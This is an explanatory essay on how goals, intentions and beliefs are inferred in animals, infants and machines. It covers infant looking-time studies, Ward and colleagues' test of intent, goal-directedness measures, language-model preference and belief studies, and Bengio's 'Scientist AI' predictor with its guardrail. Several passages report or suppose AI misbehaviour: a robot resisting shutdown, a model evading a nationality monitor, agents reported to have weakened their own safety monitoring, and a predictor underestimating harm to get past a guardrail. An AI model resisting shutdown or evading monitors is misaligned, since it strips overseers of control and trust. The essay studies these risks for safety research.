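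Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must decide whether to call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold. Judging by the cards alone, she will probably win, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have an even better hand. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and is going by the cards, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and is going by his confidence. As with the two boxes of fruit, her choice alone doesn't show which she wants.

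If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half. Her aim would then be to win money. But we would have to know that the quantity we were reading was her estimate of winning, and quantities in the brain aren't labelled. In practice it is easier to watch what she does when she knows which cards Bob holds, just as the observer learned more once she had seen the agent find the pear.

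### Dennett's answer

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, then predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. If the predictions are reliable and detailed, Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing the beliefs and desires to it, even without evidence about its internal workings. On his view, being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

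Bennett explains why predictions based on an animal's wants and beliefs can be worth making even if physiology could explain every movement. Suppose a predator threatens an animal. An observer who knows what the animal wants and believes may be able to predict that it will do something to improve its chances of escape, without knowing whether it will climb, swim or lie still. A physiologist with nearly complete knowledge of its brain might predict that it will go to a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to get away.

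Requiring predictive success also rules out some of the absurd explanations. "It wants to make whatever movements it makes" predicts nothing for an observer who has not seen the agent act. But "it wants to avoid apples and chooses the worst means" makes the same predictions as the sensible explanation. Dennett can reject this second explanation only because he assumed from the start that the agent is rational, so predictive success justifies an attribution only together with that assumption.

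Bennett agrees with Dennett that two somewhat different accounts of an animal may sometimes fit equally well, with no fact about which is correct. Only research can establish how often this happens. But an observer shouldn't conclude this too quickly. When she cannot tell whether the agent wanted the apple or the pear, she can often find out by opening both boxes in front of it and letting it choose.

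### A ball that jumps

People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Studies of infants suggest that people expect others to act efficiently from a very early age. Experimenters measure how long infants look at an event, on the theory that infants look longer at what they did not expect.

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes experiments in which infants repeatedly watched an animated ball jump over a barrier to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the ball either jumped as before or rolled straight to the other ball. Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was new. Infants who had first seen the barrier standing behind the ball, where it was not in the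 way, did not look longer at the jump.

In another experiment, a big ball chased a small one, which slipped through a gap too narrow for the big one, so the big ball had to go round. The infants never saw it catch the small ball. When the experimenters widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour, as if they had worked out its aim.

*Teleological stance*, a review that pools such experiments, finds a modest effect of 0.43 standard deviations across 36 conditions and no effect in 17 control conditions. It also finds signs that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. *A Critical Test of the Rationality Principle* also raises the concern that the actions in many experiments were odd or infrequent, so infants may have been responding to the oddity of a ball jumping over nothing. But in *Better Together*, fourteen-month-olds who saw an agent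 choose between two ways of achieving the same goal also looked longer when it took the less efficient one.

There is less evidence that young infants predict an agent's goal before it acts. FORRT's *Infants generate goal‐based action predictions*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed replication by several laboratories. Infants in that study anticipated the path the agent had taken before, not its goal. Infants may more easily be surprised by an inefficient action than predict an efficient one.

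Infants also seem to infer how much an agent wants something. Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested 80 infants in three experiments for *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017). In one, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach a square but turned back from a medium one. To reach a triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. Suppose the three jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and the character jumps only when the reward is worth more than the effort. The square must then be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the triangle between 2 and 3.

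When the character could reach both targets equally easily, infants looked longer if it chose the square. They did the same when ramps or gaps replaced the barriers. Across all three experiments, they looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when it chose the less valued target and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. The character had reached the two targets equally often, so infants could not simply have counted its visits.

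The infants' inference also depends on what the character knew. If it had mistaken the medium barrier for a low one, jumping it would not show that it valued the triangle more. Liu and colleagues had the character look up at the top of each barrier before it jumped or turned back, so infants could assume it knew how high the barrier was.

### Whether infants see striving first

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that infants can do all this without attributing any thoughts. An infant checks whether the ball's movement is an efficient way, given the barrier, to reach the place where it ends up. She need not suppose that the ball wants to be there or believes the barrier is solid. Csibra and Gergely call this the *teleological stance*. If they are right, infants first attribute something like striving, since they expect an agent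 to change its means when the obstacles change, and later attribute desires and beliefs to make sense of actions that the facts alone do not justify, such as looking for a toy in an empty box.

Csibra and Gergely admit that their experiments do not rule out the opposite view, that infants already attribute wants and beliefs to the ball. Bennett's suggestion about two-year-olds is a version of this view, because a child who assumes everyone shares her beliefs is still attributing beliefs to them. As long as the child and the agent know the same things, both views lead to the same predictions.

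Csibra and Gergely proposed testing autistic children who have difficulty attributing beliefs. If these children still expect efficient movement, recognising goals probably does not depend on attributing beliefs. Most researchers have instead tested whether young children can follow an agent that knows less than they do.

The results conflict. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* cites many studies in which children seemed to take account of false beliefs in their second year, and a few in which younger infants did. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), toddlers watched two agents each open a box, one of which held a toy that a third character wanted. If the agents had seen where the toy was, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the toy. If somebody had moved the toy without the agents seeing, the toddlers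 preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be. These toddlers seem to have used what the agents had seen to work out which one meant to help, much as the observer did to work out which fruit the agent wanted.

A much larger study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), tested whether people's anticipatory eye movements differ depending on whether the agent they are watching knows something. They did in 703 adults but not in 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from an agent's goal. Zawidzki doubts that even the successful false-belief studies show a concept of belief, and thinks an enhanced version of the teleological stance could explain their results.

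The evidence therefore favours Csibra and Gergely's order, though not decisively. Toddlers who could anticipate an action from its goal did not anticipate differently when the agent lacked knowledge, as we would expect if they learn to recognise striving before foresight. But a toddler might understand that someone is ignorant without showing it in her eye movements, and the toddlers who judged the helpers were not asked to predict anything.

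## Machines: separating what a system aims at from what it predicts

The toddlers in these studies could only watch an agent and infer its goal. An engineer can also rerun a machine from the same starting point with one thing changed. If she thinks it is pursuing a certain outcome, she can guarantee that outcome in advance and see whether the machine still acts the same way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition. An agent intended to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing the outcome under some other action would have made that other action just as good for the agent.

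### Why Bob burned his garage

In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to him, the fire costs him 2, and he doesn't care about the car.

| | Value to Bob |
|---|---|
| **He burns the garage** | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| **He doesn't, but the insurer pays anyway** | 10 |
| **He doesn't, but something else destroys the car** | 0 |

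Bob foresaw the insurer's payment and the loss of the car equally well. He intended the payment, because he would do better by leaving the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend the loss of the car, because leaving the garage alone would still get him nothing if something else were going to destroy the car.

His feelings about the car make little difference. If he regrets the loss and values it at −3, burning the garage is worth 5, while leaving it alone and losing the car anyway is worth −3. If he dislikes Alice and values the loss at 1, burning is worth 9, and he would still stay at home for a guaranteed payment of 10. In that case he welcomes a result he isn't aiming at, as Duff's factory owner does.

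But suppose he hates Alice and the loss is worth 5 to him. Burning is now worth 13, so a guaranteed payment would no longer keep him at home. Guaranteeing both the payment and the loss would keep him there, because together they are worth 15. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action as good, and count everything in it as intended. In their example, a woman donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and no single benefit would be enough. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that donors also receive.

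On Bob's figures, he starts to intend the loss of the car when that loss becomes worth more to him than the 2 he loses by lighting the fire, because he would then have lit it for that reason alone. This assumes that agents act on everything they value enough. People may not. A factory owner could value the new jobs enough to have built the factory for their sake, yet have built it only for the cheap labour. The assumption is safer for a machine that simply maximises a total, because it cannot act on one part of the total and ignore the rest.

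The definition requires foresight as well as desire. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it believes that its decision causes that outcome. They illustrate this with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

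They also prove that an intended outcome must lead to something the agent values. If a robot surgeon operates on a dying patient and he dies, it did not intend his death, since a guarantee that he would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery any better. Lord Hailsham reached the same conclusion about human surgeons. A robot that resists being switched off while fetching coffee does intend to stay on, because it could stop resisting if something else guaranteed that it stayed on. So a machine with a harmless goal can intend means that nobody asked for.

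The definition also distinguishes Bratman's two bombers. If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber could stay at home, but Strategic Bomber would still have to destroy the plant. The definition does not settle Bennett's puzzle about whether Terror Bomber intends the deaths or only the appearance of death, because the answer depends on how finely the engineer or philosopher divides the chain of causes.

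### Harm that no machine aimed at

A definition of intent that considers only aims may leave out the harm that machines are most likely to do. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, argues that an algorithm will seldom aim at a crime, but may pursue its objective so single-mindedly that it adopts a plan any person would reject as unforgivable. He therefore also wants to count as intended any side effects that the algorithm foresees as almost certain, as English law does for murder. Under a definition limited to aims, someone who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance would not intend to kill the passengers.

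Ashton adopts two refinements from legal writers. The first requires the harm to be almost certain if the agent achieves its aim, even if it is unlikely overall. If the bomb on the aircraft has a one in ten chance of going off, the passengers will probably survive, but the bomber knows that he will kill them if his plan works. The second excludes results that the agent is acting to prevent. A father who throws his child out of a burning house knows that she will be badly hurt, but he does it to save her from worse.

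Counting side effects also makes a prosecutor's job easier, because she only has to show what the algorithm predicted, not what it was aiming at. She may be able to read its predictions directly, which nobody can do with a human defendant. But some algorithms, such as the *model-free* programs Ashton mentions, have learned to play games better than any person without explicitly predicting what each move will lead to. Such a program could do obvious harm without predicting any of it. If only predicted harm counted, a company could protect itself by building machines that don't make predictions. That is a good reason to judge the company by what a prudent person would have foreseen, as Holmes did with the workman on the roof.

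The narrower definition is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what a machine will do next. If Alice moves her car, Bob will not go looking for it.

### Putting the coin in front of the player

Experimenters often cannot read a machine's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their test that needs only behaviour. The experimenter fixes the outcome in the real world and sees whether the machine acts differently. Researchers did much the same when they gave rats free food to see whether the rats would stop pressing a lever. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the agent always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by changing.

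They apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it could get the coin nearby. As long as the coin stayed on the right, nobody could have told from their routes which program was after it.

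Language models are harder to test this way because an experimenter usually changes a model's situation by changing the text it reads. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. It told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They concluded that GPT-4 had intended them to get an ambulance.

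The same reasoning gives an absurd result in another of their examples. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. The news about the ambulance might likewise have changed the answer without showing the purpose of the earlier one.

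Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, find this kind of ambiguity throughout research on deception. They describe a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second model that decides whether to approve them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been planning to evade the monitor, or have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about certain people. An experimenter could tell it that nobody was monitoring the summaries and see whether it then mentioned nationality. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn that changing the prompt can alter what a model believes, or lead it to role-play, when the experimenter meant only to change its incentives.

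Developers face the same uncertainty outside experiments. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI could not determine why some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

The tests so far ask whether a system intends a particular outcome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly its behaviour points to a goal. Their starting point is Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal when doing so helps us predict behaviour. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end or the other, and moves left or right. They model a mouse that pursues the cheese with some degree of reliability β and is otherwise as random as possible. They then compare how well this model predicts the real mouse with how well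 pure chance does. If there are *n* possible moves, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(move)] − ln(1/n)

MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, where entropy is a measure of randomness. E is the average over the mouse's actual moves, and p_β(move) is the probability the model assigns to each move.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

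A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, so it depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a small simulated world from one square to four, a program that moved perfectly scored lower, because more ways of moving would have reached the target.

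MEG does not measure foresight. Hershberger's chicks would have scored well in an ordinary runway, though they ran towards food without relying on knowledge of what running did. The first CoinRun program would also have scored well for pursuing the coin, as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this second problem and suggest changing the environment to separate real goals from accidental ones.

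They also warn that the score depends on which variables an observer chooses. Any program that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of making exactly the moves it makes, which was one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. Measuring how strongly a language model aims at producing its own text would therefore tell us little. An observer has to choose a variable beyond the text, such as what the reader does next, and may overlook what the model is aiming at.

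Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They think goal-directedness scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. If there is no cheese in the corridor, a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering about. Even if there is cheese, the mouse may be after this piece, any cheese, or anything that would satisfy its hunger. With a second mouse, each may respond to what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

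The first two of these difficulties are reasons to improve the experiments more than to give up on objectivity. An experimenter can put the cheese back, replace it with a nut, or feed the mouse first. She chooses the test but not how the mouse responds. An observer with different interests might study how the mouse responds to nuts and never study its hunger, and both could be right about the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger case if they mean that no single number can measure how goal-directed a system is without reference to a list of possible goals.

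*Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explicitly relies on an observer to propose desires that a program or a human driver might have. The method then calculates how much of the behaviour these desires explain, and how likely the agent is to fulfil an intention once the observer has attributed it. The proposed desires may leave much of the behaviour unexplained, in which case the observer can propose others.

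A good fit matters most with language models, because people readily see purposes in them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people attributed understanding even to ELIZA, an early chatbot that showed only superficial signs of it. Fluent replies are therefore weak evidence that a model wants anything.

### Preferences that did not motivate

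A language model's choices between pairs of outcomes often form a consistent ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings affect how well models work. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving some number of people of a given nationality, saving animals of a given species, and adopting a given policy. On average, a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices.

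The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for one in the bottom third. Three other models, which were not told about the promised funding, judged which piece was better.

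| Comparison | How often the first version won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because a direct request for effort produced better essays than the ordinary prompt. Promising an outcome they preferred produced essays no better than the ordinary prompt did, so they weren't already doing their best for every promised outcome. Larger differences in preference had no more effect than small ones, and letting the models reason before they wrote didn't help either.

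If a desire is a disposition to bring an outcome about, these rankings are not desires, at least for this kind of work. They resemble a person's opinion about which of two strangers should win a lottery. Zhou and Ackerman draw a similar conclusion and add that a model with alarming preferences is therefore not necessarily dangerous. They also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences did affect what they advised about donations and which requests they refused, so a ranking may influence some behaviour without affecting effort.

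However, a lack of foresight could produce the same result as a lack of desire. Suppose that extra effort raises a model's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4. The effort is worth a tenth of the value of the outcome if the model treats the sponsor's promise as real, but nothing if it treats the sponsor as fictional, however strongly it prefers the outcome. Researchers could test for this by asking the models how likely the sponsor is to pay, or by using a task in which the models can see that their work has an effect.

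The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised consequence can affect the quality of the work. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the remaining work was worse than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor. An agent that wanted to prevent the harm would write worse entries, since a poor entry is less likely to win. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes they thought developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may write less well when a prompt mentions such causes. Ward and colleagues' definition suggests testing this by telling the model that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause whoever wins. A model that wrote badly to prevent the funding would then have no reason to, so if its work is still worse, it was not writing badly for that reason.

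Zhou and Ackerman tested models only on writing and translation, and they left out the latest frontier models because of cost. They accept that models might pursue their preferences in other settings, or that future models might do so.

### Beliefs that predicted behaviour

The evidence that language models act on something like belief is stronger. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases of each of three tasks: judging whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Every model answered 16 questions about each case. In some it estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and in others it made a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

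Smolin and Wilder then tried to represent each model's view of a case by one number between 0 and 1, which they inferred from some of its answers and used to predict the others. For the most capable models, when two answers differed, the predictions typically put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. With the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the answers.

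The study also varied the stakes. Suppose a prompt states that missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient. If *p* is the probability of disease, testing is better when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one third. A prompt can also set this threshold by stating it directly or by offering a bet that wins two points or loses one. The strongest model stayed close to the required threshold in all three versions. Weaker models changed their thresholds with the wording and often needed more confidence before betting.

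The experimenters supplied the values in these prompts, so a model could use its beliefs to serve a goal it had just been given. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, any motivation had to come from the models' own rankings. The two studies used partly different models and very different tasks, so together they only suggest that a system can have usable foresight without much desire of its own. A belief that a patient is ill becomes foresight only when the model combines it with the stated costs to work out what testing or not testing would lead to.

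An inferred belief may also not belong to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times and give a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on the preceding line of reasoning. Predicting what a model will do therefore requires knowing the reasoning it has just produced, as well as which model it is.

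### A machine that only predicts

If foresight can exist without desire, engineers might build a machine that has only foresight. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and estimate the probability of various answers to a question, but would not act to bring about any state of the world. Bengio now leads this work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

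The proposal starts from two ways current systems might acquire goals. People write in order to persuade, sell or defend themselves, so a model that learns to imitate their writing may also learn to imitate their aims. Developers then reward models for answers that people like, which teaches the models to produce answers for their effects.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how they hope to avoid both. They would rewrite the training data so that "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person said so at a certain time. The machine then has to explain why people make such claims, so reading many false ones teaches it about the people who make them, without teaching it that the claims are true. They would also prevent any information about an answer's consequences from influencing the training, which they call *consequence invariance*. The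 machine then has no opportunity to learn to steer towards good results, because it never learns whether its answers led to good or bad ones.

Such a machine could still foresee the effects of its own answers, and Fornasiere and colleagues themselves raise an objection based on this. Suppose a government asks the machine how likely a bank is to fail, and publishes the answer. If the answer is 5%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the answer is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a concern for accuracy does not determine which one to give. Velleman's theory of intention faced the same problem in the example of Marta's free afternoon.

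Rewarding the machine for accuracy after the event would make this worse. A common penalty for a forecast is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast, because an almost certain outcome is easier to predict. The machine would therefore learn to start the run on the bank, even if it were rewarded only for accuracy.

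Fornasiere and colleagues reply that the machine should be trained only on hypothetical questions, such as "If you were to answer 99%, how likely would the bank be to fail?" It can answer 5% for one hypothetical forecast and 99% for the other without choosing between them. They admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure that it answers such questions accurately. For cases where someone must then choose which forecast to publish, the researchers suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as choosing the least certain forecast. Here that would be 5%, which is further from certainty than 99%. But if the two self-fulfilling forecasts were 1% and 90%, following the same rule would mean publishing 90% and ruining the bank, even though no desire about the outcome influenced the choice.

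*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. For instance, if answering raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.70. If the designers set the limit at 0.5, the system withholds the answer.

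The guardrail relies on the machine's own predictions, so a machine with a hidden goal might get round it by underestimating the harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce such a machine. To cause serious harm, it would have to give wrong estimates in a coordinated way across many questions. For example, if a plan needed twenty particular underestimates, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all twenty occurring would be 1 in 10²⁰. The proof assumes that dangerous machines are rare among those that training could produce, and that training doesn't favour them, because it never rewards an answer for its consequences. It doesn't require the errors to be independent, as they are in this example.

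The proof applies only if engineers can build a system that meets these assumptions. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the training data must achieve but do not give a complete method for doing it. They also measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so the proof does not cover dangers that the data do not reveal. It also does not cover people who deliberately misuse honest predictions.

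According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026), LawZero is still building the system, which it intends partly as a guardrail for other machines. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch; the predictor would estimate what could happen if it did. In his introduction to an interview with Bengio, Wiblin (2026) reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor could form the basis of a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be as sound in practice and fear that it will come too late, because other companies' systems are improving quickly.

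If engineers build an agent on the predictor, they will have to give it goals. Bengio and colleagues want to put these in separate code that people can inspect, much as an active inference model keeps its preferences in a separate table. Even without an agent, somebody has to decide which harms the guardrail should look for and how much extra risk to accept. The predictor can estimate that an answer doubles the chance of a bank failure, but it can't determine from its data whether that increase is too much.
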